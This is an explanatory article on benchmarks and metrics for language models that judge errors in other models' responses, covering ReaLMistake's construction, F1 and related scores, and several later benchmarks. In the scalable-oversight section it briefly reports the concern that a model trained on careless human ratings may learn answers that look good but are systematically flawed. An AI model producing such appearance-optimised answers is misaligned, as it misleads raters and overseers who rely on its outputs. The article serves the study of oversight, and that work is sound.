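# Language models as detectors of errors in other models' responses: benchmarks, metrics and F2 comparisons

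## What does it mean for a language model to detect another model's errors?

In error detection, one language model judges whether another model's response contains an error. The detector reads the response and the input that the first model received, which may include a question, a list of requirements or a source document. A person also checks the response and labels it as containing an error or not. Researchers score the detector by comparing its verdicts with these labels.

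Error detection depends on labelling responses as correct or incorrect, so the task makes sense only where careful people agree on the label. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, restrict it to what they call objective errors: faulty reasoning, failure to follow an instruction, claims that depart from the supplied text, and false statements of fact. Their counterexample is summarisation. Whether a summary picks out the important content of a document is partly a matter of taste, so a detector is not wrong just because it disagrees with one reader.

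The simplest detector is a single judge, one model that gives one verdict on each response. The researcher writes a prompt that defines what counts as an error and asks for a classification, often with an explanation. In a multi-model system, the models either judge separately, with a fixed rule such as a majority vote to combine their verdicts, or exchange arguments before a final verdict. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) motivate such systems by observing that models differ in what they know and in the mistakes they tend to make.

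The most direct use of a verdict is to have software discard the flagged response and ask the first model for another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studies the pure form of this, in which a model keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one. A verdict can also prompt the first model to revise its response. The word "error" alone gives the model little information about what to fix, so the critics described in *DeepCritic* (2025) write out what is wrong, and the first model uses that critique to refine its output.

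The most ambitious use of error detection is to supervise models whose work people cannot fully check, a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and those ratings are only as reliable as the raters' ability to notice mistakes. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) warned that if raters check carelessly, a model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. The proposed remedy is to have models point out errors to raters, because confirming a bug is easier than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reported that model critics caught substantially more bugs than qualified people paid to review the code, although people had inserted those bugs on purpose.

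The consequences of a mistake differ between these uses. Rejecting a correct response in software results in one more attempt, while an error that a supervisor misses enters the training data or reaches the user.

### Neighbouring tasks

Several tasks in research on model judges resemble error detection, but their scores are not comparable with error-detection scores. In ranking, the judge sees two responses to the same input and picks the better one. In step-finding, it reads a solution divided into steps and returns the first incorrect step. In passage marking, it returns the words that contain the error. *FLAWS* (2025) uses passage marking on scientific papers with inserted errors. The models return excerpts, and an attempt succeeds if any excerpt corresponds to the known faulty text.

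Locating an error is harder than saying that one exists. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives judges two conversations, one of which has a single flaw in a single turn. A judge earns credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw, because it could otherwise pick the right conversation for the wrong reason. A yes/no task lacks this check. Kamoi and colleagues read their detectors' explanations and found that open-source models often reasoned wrongly even when their verdicts were right, so some of the credit in a yes/no score goes to verdicts that were right by luck.

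### Counting the verdicts

Take 140 responses, of which 87 contain an error and 53 are correct. (One of the sets in ReaLMistake, the benchmark that Kamoi and colleagues built, has this composition.) Suppose that a detector flags 74 of the 87 erroneous responses and 15 of the 53 correct ones. A confusion matrix lays out the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 74 | 13 | 87 |
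| Correct | 15 | 38 | 53 |
| Total | 89 | 51 | 140 |

Every common score is a ratio of entries in this table.

- The base rate, the share of responses that contain an error, is 87/140 = 62.1%. It describes the dataset and owes nothing to the detector.
- Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, is (74 + 38)/140 = 80.0%.
- Precision, the share of flagged responses that do contain an error, is 74/89 = 83.1%.
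- Recall, the share of erroneous responses that the detector flags, is 74/87 = 85.1%.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of correct responses that the detector flags, is 15/53 = 28.3%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 74/(2 × 74 + 15 + 13) = 84.1%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector with very poor precision cannot get a high F1 through recall alone. F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F2, which Chen and colleagues use, gives more weight to recall. The formula for F1 does not include the 38 correct responses that the detector rightly passed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reject F1 for choosing judges largely for this reason. They want to estimate how often models misbehave, and wrongly flagged responses distort that estimate as much as missed ones.

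Recall and the false-alarm rate each use only one row of the table, so they do not depend on the base rate, the share of responses that contain an error. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the base rate. If only 75 of 1,000 responses contained an error, the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would flag about 64 of the 75 and about 262 of the 925 correct responses. Precision would fall from 83.1% to just under 20%, and F1 from 84.1% to about 32%.

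The column of passed responses matters most for rejection. Of the 51 responses that the detector passed, 38 (74.5%) are correct, compared with 37.9% of all 140. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* shows that with unlimited attempts, the correctness of the accepted answers converges to the share of passed responses that are correct. That paper calls this share precision because it uses "positive" to mean a correct solution, whereas here "positive" always means an error. Readers comparing published figures need to check which convention applies, because "recall" can mean either the share of good responses accepted or the share of bad responses caught.

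Accuracy is the most familiar of these numbers and hides the most. Two invented detectors on the same 140 responses make the point:

| | Cautious | Trigger-happy |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous responses flagged (of 87) | 50 | 82 |
| Correct responses flagged (of 53) | 3 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Precision | 94.3% | 70.1% |
| Recall | 57.5% | 94.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.7% | 66.0% |
| F1 | 71.4% | 80.4% |

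Both detectors give 100 correct verdicts out of 140. The cautious one misses 37 errors, while the one that flags more readily misses 5 but also flags two thirds of the correct responses. A team that wants to stop dangerous mistakes and has people to review the false alarms would choose the second detector. The first might well suit a team that discards flagged responses unread and pays to replace each one.

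When errors are rare, a judge with higher accuracy can find fewer of them. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a safety policy. The judge with an accuracy of 0.90 finds 47 of the violations, while the judge with an accuracy of 0.85 finds 63.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a more extreme example. Fourteen models judged feedback that language models had written on school pupils' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, while approving everything would give an accuracy of 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback (53.5%) and the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback (83.8%).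 By the same calculation, its accuracy is roughly 82%, well below the 92.5% from approving everything.

### Why a good ranker can be a poor detector

A judge that ranks two responses always picks a winner, even when both are wrong. Given two faulty proofs, it may rightly prefer the one with the smaller gap, whereas an error detector should flag both. It also picks a winner when the responses are nearly equal in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored responses separately on a ten-point scale, they gave scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average, respectively. When the two models compared the same responses side by side, they still picked winners, and for many of the near-tied questions the winner changed from one run to the next.

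Ranking responses cannot establish whether any of them is good, however many comparisons are made. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, gives each item i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every prediction the same. Comparisons among responses to one input therefore don't determine the level of their scores, and a cut-off that separates good from bad responses to that input can't be carried over to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses during training: the training signal concerns which response to a given prompt should score higher, not whether either is good.

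Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, measured the gain from adding the score level that comparisons leave out. They studied search results rather than model responses, but the algebra is identical. A model first ranked the documents for each query by comparison, then checked each document against five yes/no criteria, the same for all queries, and its answers set the level. The correlation between a query's average score and the average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The order of documents within each query did not change, so the whole gain came from information that the comparisons could not supply.

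The same weakness appears when models judge responses one at a time. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used 403 matched pairs in which one response drew appropriately on what the user had revealed earlier and the other did not. When five evaluators compared the responses side by side, they picked the better one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response alone from 1 to 5, the better one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the worse one scored higher in about 1%. Nearly all the failures in individual scoring were therefore ties, which no cut-off can separate.

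A score that ranks individual responses well still needs a threshold to become a verdict. Each threshold yields a different detector, with its own recall and false-alarm rate. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows how much information a poor threshold can lose. It evaluates the probability of a "yes" from the judge, both as a graded score and as a yes/no verdict. For Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics, the graded score has an ROC area of 0.873. This is the chance that the score puts a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. The yes/no verdict has an area of 0.582. For Gemma 3 the drop is smaller, from 0.848 to 0.703.

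Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a binary verdict cannot preserve a ranking of many values. But if recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by at most d at every threshold, the area under the ROC curve could be at most ½ + d − d²/2. An area of 0.873 therefore means that at some threshold the gap must be at least about 0.50. The gap for Qwen2.5's verdict is 0.16, so its threshold lost most of the separation available from the signal.

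Ranking whole models requires even less accuracy from a judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. One small judge, Mistral 7B, agreed only moderately with people on individual answers (66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement), yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A judge that is equally lenient with every model still ranks them correctly, but when it is used as a detector, the same leniency makes it miss errors.

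A model's success at comparing responses is therefore weak evidence that it can detect errors, and the two abilities can be measured separately. Tang and colleagues asked 21 judges to score conversations both individually and in pairs, and the two rankings of the judges agreed only broadly, with a rank correlation of 0.809. On a ten-point scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored sound conversations more than 4 points higher than flawed ones on average, while the gap for the three weakest judges was less than 1 point. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that rankings are suitable for comparing systems, but that testing detectors requires a human label on each individual response.

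## How is a benchmark of real model errors built?

Kamoi and colleagues built ReaLMistake in early 2024 from 900 human-labeled responses. GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, generated 420 of them, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, generated the other 480. The errors are natural, meaning that nobody told the models to make mistakes. Natural errors are hard to collect in large numbers because the requests must be ones that a strong model often gets wrong, but the people checking the responses must still agree on which are wrong.

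### Requirements and criteria

The errors had to meet four requirements. Annotators had to be able to label them objectively, with a yes/no verdict and high agreement. The errors had to resemble those in practical use, which excluded word sorting and chess, tasks used in earlier studies. They had to be varied, whereas SummEdits, an earlier benchmark with 6,348 labelled responses, covers only departures from a source text. Finally, strong models of the time had to make these errors.

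The benchmark needs tasks that are hard enough for strong models to make mistakes but easy enough for annotators to label reliably. Strong models made too few mistakes in grade-school mathematics, while questions that require expert knowledge or very long documents would have been too hard for the annotators. Kamoi and colleagues therefore looked for short requests with a feature known to cause errors in language models: several requirements to satisfy at once, texts to compare, or a small mistake to notice. The inputs are a few hundred words long and require no more than high-school mathematics and facts in Wikipedia.

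They also settled the grounds for calling a response wrong before they designed the tasks, so that no other grounds should arise. Each of their four kinds of objective error became a criterion:

- *Reasoning correctness*: the reasoning in the response is logically valid.
- *Instruction-following*: the response meets the requirements stated in the input. This criterion is objective only if the requirements are.
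- *Context-faithfulness*: the response agrees with the text supplied in the input and ignores no part of it. If the input forbids outside knowledge, the response uses none.
- *Parameterized knowledge*: the facts that the model recalls from training, as opposed to reading them in the input, are true.

These criteria correspond to what a response depends on, namely the instructions, the supplied text, the model's reasoning and the knowledge stored in its parameters.

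### The three tasks

In the first task, the model writes a mathematics problem that meets a set of requirements, then solves it. Some of the requirements come from AQuA, a dataset of algebra word problems with worked solutions. GPT-4 extracted properties of each AQuA problem, such as its topic, a key phrase and the operations in its solution, and a script recorded which types of number it contains. Two to four of these properties became requirements for a new problem. Every input also includes the same general requirements, such as that the answer must be unique and that the problem must contain no unnecessary information.

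One input was a request for a problem about relative speed on a circular track. The problem had to include the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour", and its solution had to involve division, rounding to the nearest whole number, integers, numbers with one and with two decimal places, and fractions. GPT-4 wrote a problem about how far Marla runs in 2.5 hours on a 400-metre track and correctly calculated 32 kilometres, so a detector that checked only the arithmetic would pass this response. The annotator marked an instruction-following error because the problem involves no relative speed, the solution rounds nothing, and no number has two decimal places.

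The second task, fact verification, uses WiCE, an earlier dataset by Kamoi and others that pairs claims (sentences from Wikipedia) with the web pages they cite. Those pages are too long to include in full, so each input contains only the sentences that bear on the claim and some random ones. The model has to check every piece of information in the claim, cite line numbers, and conclude that the claim is supported, not supported, or unclear. "Not supported" is the right conclusion if the evidence omits or contradicts any part of the claim.

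One claim is that the rugby league player Mick Adams was born in Widnes, England, and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The evidence is a BBC report of his death. GPT-4 wrote that the report confirms his birthplace but gives no place of death, and concluded that the claim was unclear. The annotator found three faults. The report describes Adams as a former captain of Widnes but does not give his birthplace. GPT-4 did not check his age, which is in the headline. And since the report gives no place of death, GPT-4 should have concluded that the claim was "not supported".

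The third task, answerability, starts from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model must answer from memory, without seeing the articles, or call the question unanswerable if it contains a falsehood or requires knowledge from after a stated date. Kamoi and colleagues tried to make questions unanswerable in three ways, each used for a third of the set. For the first third, GPT-4 added a true detail containing a number and then changed the number. For the second, it added a true detail and changed something other than a number. The remaining third have a date limit one year before a year mentioned in the source articles. None of these methods is certain to work, so some questions are still answerable.

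One question places the Grieg crater on Mars and asks in which era the Norwegian composer it is named after composed. The crater is on Mercury. GPT-4 answered that Grieg composed in the Romantic era but repeated the false location, which is an error of parameterized knowledge. The question includes the false location deliberately, but nobody told GPT-4 to overlook it, so its error is still natural.

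The tasks produced errors at the following rates (the counts follow from the published percentages):

| Task | GPT-4 responses with an error | Llama 2 70B responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Problem generation (AQuA) | 87 of 140 (62.1%) | 128 of 160 (80.0%) |
| Fact verification (WiCE) | 88 of 140 (62.9%) | 129 of 160 (80.6%) |
| Answerability (HotpotQA) | 87 of 140 (62.1%) | 130 of 160 (81.2%) |

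Of the 900 responses, 649 (72%) contain an error. For GPT-4, each task mainly produced the intended kind of error: 57.1% of the generated problems break an instruction, 45.0% of the verifications misread or skip part of the text, and 40.7% of the answerability responses contain a false statement or miss one in the question. A response can have more than one kind of error.

### Labels and human agreement

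Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the responses. They worked from a nine-page guide and practised on five difficult cases per task. Anyone who made major mistakes received feedback and five more cases. The training took about two weeks. One annotator then labelled each response, and another verified the label. The annotation took about 90 hours, or six minutes per response.

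Annotators chose "not sure" when they could not decide, for instance because the input was invalid or the mistake was too minor. Kamoi and colleagues removed these cases, along with responses whose errors fell outside the four criteria, such as bad grammar. They removed 3.8% of cases in total, or about 36 responses if 900 remained.

The annotation rules are strict. A mathematics solution contains an error if it ends by verifying its own answer, because the input forbids that. A fact verification contains an error if it skips part of the claim, even if its conclusion is right. An answerability response contains an error if it correctly rejects the question but makes a false statement along the way. Many users would not mind such flaws, but the strictness helps annotators agree, because they can compare a response with written rules and seldom need to judge whether a flaw matters.

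On the answerability task, annotators had to check the facts in Wikipedia or another reliable source. The detectors that Kamoi and colleagues tested received only the input and the response, so they had to rely on knowledge from training.

To measure agreement, experts judged 35 responses from each of the six sets, and Kamoi and colleagues scored their verdicts against the labels as they would a detector's. The average F1 was 95.7. This is the main evidence that the labels are reliable, because a second annotator who verifies an existing label may be influenced by it. For comparison, flagging every response would give an average F1 of about 83, because most of the responses contain errors.

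The experts also agreed less on GPT-4's responses, where their F1 averaged 92.0, than on Llama 2 70B's, where it averaged 99.4. Some of Llama 2's errors are obvious. In its version of the Marla problem, for example, she completes 32 laps per hour and takes about one minute per lap.

The experts' mistakes on GPT-4's responses were mostly missed errors. On the mathematics problems, their precision was 100% and their recall 81.8%, which is consistent with finding 18 of 22 errors and raising no false alarms. Corrected for chance, their agreement with the labels was about 76 out of 100. With only 22 errors, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from roughly 61% to 93%. Both annotators may also have overlooked errors in some of the 251 responses labelled correct, and if a detector found one, it would be counted as a false alarm.

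### How objective are the labels?

The low removal rate of 3.8% shows that the tasks suit the criteria, but it does not measure how much of ordinary use the benchmark leaves out. Most of the filtering happened earlier, when Kamoi and colleagues chose the tasks. Summarisation, open-ended writing and advice were never candidates. A detector's score on ReaLMistake is therefore evidence of how well it finds breaches of explicit rules and errors in checkable facts and inferences. The score gives little indication of how the detector would handle a response that is misleading or unhelpful but contains no definite error.

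Kamoi and colleagues partly concede this. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that nobody can evaluate detectors where people cannot tell whether a response is wrong. In the revised version, they call such evaluation "difficult" and add a section proposing benchmarks of ambiguous errors, in which several annotators judge each response and their verdicts are averaged. They also list the obstacles: the annotators would have to represent the views of people in general, the work would cost more, and it is unclear how to score a detector's yes/no verdict when annotators disagree.

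Some ambiguity remains even in tasks chosen for objectivity. The Marla input forbids approximation in the solution but also requires rounding. Its requirement about number types can mean that every listed type must appear or that only those types may appear. The annotator took the first reading and objected to the lack of numbers with two decimal places, but did not mention that fractions were missing too. A later version of GPT-4, acting as detector, seems to have taken the second reading. Some rules also require subjective judgment, such as the one that counts "unnatural and unnecessary" solution steps as reasoning errors.

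Such disputes arise even in formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports many annotation errors and ambiguities in two datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas, and calls curation "an inherently subjective process" despite every effort to stay objective. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in a group of existing datasets are wrong, and finds that such errors can make models look considerably worse than they are. The experts disagreed with about 10% of the labels on GPT-4's responses in ReaLMistake. Some of those disagreements must be the experts' own mistakes, so the share of wrong labels is probably lower, but wrong labels could still cause small differences between two detectors' scores.

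The error categories deserve less trust than the yes/no labels because the agreement test covered only the labels. The paper prints six annotated responses, and at least two have questionable categories. In the Adams example, GPT-4 misread the evidence, which the guide classes as a context-faithfulness error, but the annotator recorded instruction-following and reasoning errors. Llama 2 70B also placed the Grieg crater on Mars, but the annotator recorded only a reasoning error. An explanation of another Adams response mentions an "Eric" who appears nowhere in the item. All of these responses contain errors, so the yes/no labels are right.

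### Errors by design

Kamoi and colleagues designed the tasks so that GPT-4 would fail more than half the time, which they say made errors efficient to collect. At six minutes per response, finding GPT-4's 262 errors took about 42 hours. If one response in twenty had contained an error, finding the same number would have required about 5,240 responses and 524 hours. A benchmark with a realistic error rate would have taken far longer to build or contained very few errors.

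The resulting base rate does not measure how often the two models made errors in ordinary use, and Kamoi and colleagues do not estimate that. Precision and F1 on ReaLMistake therefore do not carry over to a setting where errors are rare. They also cannot be compared between the two halves of the benchmark, since flagging every response gives an F1 of about 77 on GPT-4's responses and about 89 on Llama 2 70B's.

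Recall and the false-alarm rate avoid that problem, but they depend on which errors are in the set. Kamoi and colleagues defend the tasks as realistic because they involve skills that practical applications need, such as arithmetic and checking facts, which is a fair reason to prefer them to chess. The requests are still artificial, since few people ask for a mathematics problem with a prescribed set of number types, or slip a false detail into a question to see whether the model notices. The errors occur naturally in the models' responses, but because the requests are artificial, a detector may find them easier or harder to spot than errors in everyday use.

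GPT-4 also helped to write the inputs. Kamoi and colleagues argue that this had little influence on the mathematics task, where GPT-4 only extracted properties from existing problems. Their argument does not cover the answerability task, where GPT-4 invented falsehoods and then had to notice them. The set could therefore contain more falsehoods that seem plausible to GPT-4 than if another author had written them.

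### Old responses and public labels

The errors in ReaLMistake were collected in February 2024 from 2023 models that were strong by the standards of that time. Chen and colleagues use ReaLMistake as their primary testbed, with newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 as detectors. This tests whether a newer model can find an older model's mistakes, but scalable oversight requires detectors to find the mistakes of models at least as capable as themselves. Those mistakes may be subtler or of a different kind.

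Researchers could repeat the procedure with current models. The inputs are available, and if labeling a response still takes six minutes, another 900 labels would take about 90 hours. It would be harder to find tasks on which current models often fail and annotators can agree.

The labels have also been public since 2024, on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Any model trained on web data collected since then may have had them in its training data. In *PITMuS*, Tasnim and Hossain (2026) describe the same risk for public collections of software bugs, and say the risk grows as models train on large public corpora. They propose generating new bugs from software versions chosen with a model's training cutoff in mind. Kamoi and colleagues do not discuss the problem, but their results should be free of it because they ran their detectors in February and March 2024,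 before their paper appeared.

The effect on later detectors is hard to predict. The GitHub repository also contains the original detectors' outputs, many of them wrong, so a model trained on it could have learned wrong verdicts along with the correct labels. A newer model's higher score on ReaLMistake could reflect better detection, memorization of some labels, or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

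## How do other benchmarks define and collect errors?

In ReaLMistake, a detector gives one verdict on a whole response. In other benchmarks, it has to find the first wrong step of a solution, quote the faulty passage or describe each mistake. The errors in these benchmarks may be natural or injected, and some benchmarks pair every wrong response with a correct one. Each of these choices changes what a score means, and two papers can use "F1" for different calculations.

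### The first wrong step

BIG-Bench Mistake, an early benchmark for finding the wrong step in a solution, comes from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). It contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. Each label gives the first step with a mistake, or shows that there is none. In one example, PaLM 2 has to sort four words alphabetically and makes its first mistake in the fourth step, where it drops the word "hypochlorite" from its list.

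At least three annotators checked each solution to four of the puzzles and stopped at the first wrong step. They needed no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was at least 0.979 on every puzzle. Software did most of the labelling for the bracket puzzle.

Even on such clear-cut errors, GPT-4, the best model of 2023, named the correct step, or correctly found no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. Tyen and colleagues asked models for one answer about the whole solution, for a yes/no verdict on each step, or for written reasoning before each of those verdicts. As the models produced more output per solution, they accepted fewer of the solutions that had no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgment is another chance to raise a false alarm. For example, a judge that wrongly rejects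 5% of correct steps, independently of each other, would reject 46% of correct twelve-step solutions.

They also tested whether a reported mistake predicts a wrong final answer. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 78 on their weighted F1, because 85% of the answers in this test were wrong. The models scored below 78 in 40 of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and puzzle.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the step-finding test with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It reports that conventional models do poorly on all five puzzles, while reasoning models show an emerging ability to find the errors.

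*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same task to harder mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Only the first error counts, because later steps can be hard to judge. If one step gives x = 2 where the right value is 3, the next steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong number, and it is debatable whether they are correct.

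The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. Three of them checked each solution. If they disagreed, one or two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but the benchmark probably contains too few of the errors that experts find hardest to locate.

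The labels also show that a correct final answer is poor evidence of correct reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step in the grade-school set and 51.8% did in Omni-MATH, one of the olympiad-level sets.

ProcessBench defines F1 as the harmonic mean 2ac/(a + c), where a is the share of erroneous solutions for which the model names exactly the right step and c is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Unlike the standard F1, this score does not use precision.

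Suppose a model reviews the 759 erroneous and 241 correct solutions from Omni-MATH. It flags 645 of the erroneous solutions but correctly locates the error in only 455, and it wrongly flags 72 of the correct ones. The ordinary F1 of its yes/no verdicts is 2 × 645/(2 × 645 + 72 + 114) = 87.4%. ProcessBench's F1 is only 64.6%, because it is the harmonic mean of the share of erroneous solutions in which the model correctly locates the error (455/759 = 59.9%) and the share of correct solutions it leaves unflagged (169/241 = 70.1%).

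Part of the gap comes from the 190 solutions that the model flagged at the wrong step. A model that flags every solution has an ordinary F1 of 86.3% on this set but a ProcessBench F1 of zero, because it accepts no correct solution. The ProcessBench score also doesn't depend on the share of solutions that contain an error. On the grade-school set, where only about half do, a model with the same rates would still score 64.6%, while its ordinary F1 would fall to about 80%.

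In the original tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini did better than QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open model, which was roughly level with GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues also tested process reward models, which are trained specifically to score each step. On the harder problems, existing process reward models did worse than general models with a suitable prompt.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses ProcessBench, with the same F1, to compare newer process reward models. The strongest model used a large additional set of step labels, while a model trained on automatically generated labels scored very low.

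In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) scored models' verdicts on solutions separately from their explanations of the errors. One of their datasets has 191 correct solutions to graduate-level science questions and 191 flawed ones written by experts. The best F1 for verdicts was 79.9%. Correct solutions were the positive class, so a model that accepted every solution would score 66.7%. The best model described the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions.

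GPT-4o's verdicts on this set were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it identified the errors less often. Some of the errors are hard to identify even with help. When OpenAI's o3 received the correct solution along with the flawed one, its description of the error matched the label in only 78.5% of cases. When arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of cases and human experts in 26.4%.

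### Quoted passages and described errors

Outside mathematics, responses often have no numbered steps, so a detector has to indicate the error another way. In *FLAWS*, it quotes the faulty text. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, object that people can mark the same error in several ways and that a marked passage can be ambiguous. In one example, a summary says the police ordered a company to cease operations, when they had let it continue. Highlighting that phrase could mean that there was no such order, or that someone else gave it.

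FINAL, a benchmark by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, uses short descriptions of each error. It is based on DeFacto, an earlier dataset in which annotators explained why summaries disagreed with their source texts. The researchers rewrote these explanations so that each description covers one error. A language model then suggested further errors, which the researchers accepted or rejected. This second pass raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto lists as consistent.

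Errors that both people and language models overlook would still be missing. The finished benchmark has 1,405 summaries, 1,121 of which contain at least one error. Each summary had one annotator. In a check of the second pass on 150 examples, two annotators agreed in 88% of cases.

FINAL counts any information that the source text does not support as an error, even if it is true. For example, a summary that correctly names the asteroid Ryugu contains an error if the source mentions only "an asteroid". Such true additions were the most common errors that the four tested models missed. When annotators replaced them with similar but false ones, 88.1% were detected. Knowledge that helps a model check facts in ReaLMistake can therefore make it miss errors in FINAL.

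Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1, 0.67, with a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.66. These scores are calculated over individual errors, so they are not comparable with an F1 for verdicts on whole summaries.

Asking for descriptions also changed the verdicts. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared two ways to decide whether a summary contains any error. They either asked the model directly for a yes/no answer, or asked it to list every error and counted the summary as faulty if it listed any. The direct question gave higher precision but lower recall and F1. When a model's yes/no answer decided whether it went on to list errors, the average recall for individual errors fell from 0.57 to 0.42. They suggest that looking for every error may make a model read more thoroughly.

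### Injected and natural errors

The summaries in FINAL contain natural errors, and its history shows how easily annotators miss some of them. Injecting errors avoids much of this problem. A researcher has a model or a person alter a presumably correct response, so it is known from the start where the error is and what kind it is.

To create the errors in *FLAWS*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each listed the main claims of 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, then rewrote passages to undermine one claim at a time. Each model discarded the errors it considered too easy, searched for the rest in a fresh session and discarded those it found. This left 468 of GPT 5's 9,154 errors and 1,287 of Gemini's 4,025. The benchmark keeps one error per paper from each model, for a total of 713 cases.

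A detector may return up to ten excerpts, in order of importance. GPT 5 did best in 2025. Its excerpts included the inserted error in 39.1% of cases, and its first excerpt included it in 9.0%. These figures are a form of recall. Because every paper contains an inserted error and the benchmark does not penalize wrong excerpts, it gives no false-alarm rate. GPT 5 typically returned nine excerpts and Gemini 2.5 Pro four, which probably explains part of the difference between their scores.

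The label of an injected error is certain only if the original was correct and the change made it wrong. *FLAWS* relies on peer review for the correctness of the original, but peer review misses some mistakes. To check that the changes introduced errors, annotators examined 118 inserted errors and judged 110 valid. Some of the other eight only restated limitations that the paper already had.

For *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) took lines from real programs on GitHub and had Claude Sonnet change one element in each: a method name, a parameter, a variable or an imported package. They ran both versions of each program and kept the pair only if the original ran without errors and the altered one failed with the expected error message. Three experts then reviewed the 1,957 remaining pairs, rejecting 6 and editing 207, which left 1,951 pairs in seven programming languages.

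Delulu's labels are about as certain as labels can be, but they cover only errors that stop a program from running. Erfanian and colleagues left out faulty logic and outdated functions because confirming those would have required project-specific tests or human judgment. A detector could therefore do well on Delulu and still miss errors in programs that run but give the wrong result.

Injected errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. An injected error is deliberate, whereas a natural error often reflects a mistake that the model did not detect, and a detector with similar training may miss it too. Similarly, models overlooked true additions in FINAL that were unsupported by the source but matched the models' own knowledge. By contrast, *FLAWS* and Delulu favour errors that had fooled at least one strong model, so their errors may be harder to notice than most natural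 ones.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) argue that errors produced on request inevitably differ from those in ordinary use. They also object to collecting natural errors with questions chosen by researchers, as in ReaLMistake, because such questions tend to be simpler and more uniform than real users' questions. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 800 responses from 400 conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. An error appears in 251 responses (31.4%), and the share is 60% on mathematics and number problems.

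Even this sample is selective. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, removed unsafe ones, and left out topics dominated by stories or code because such responses are hard to judge objectively. They then chose the most typical conversations from the remaining topics. The 31.4% rate therefore applies to a filtered set of exchanges with 2023 models, and error rates in everyday use today could be quite different.

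The labels are also less certain than those for injected errors. Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, and one labelled the other half. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In one ambiguous case, a user asked how to make amphetamine, and the model described the drug instead. The response is labelled an error because it does not answer the question, but a detector could reasonably treat it as a refusal.

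The best single detector in AuthenHallu was Qwen-3-32B, with an F1 of 63.9%. It caught 64.5% of the errors and flagged about 17% of the correct responses. Its F1 rose to 64.3% when it could read the first exchange before judging the second. Flagging every response would give an F1 of 47.8%. The average F1 between two human annotators was 73.8%, so some of the detector's mistakes may be on responses that people also disagree about.

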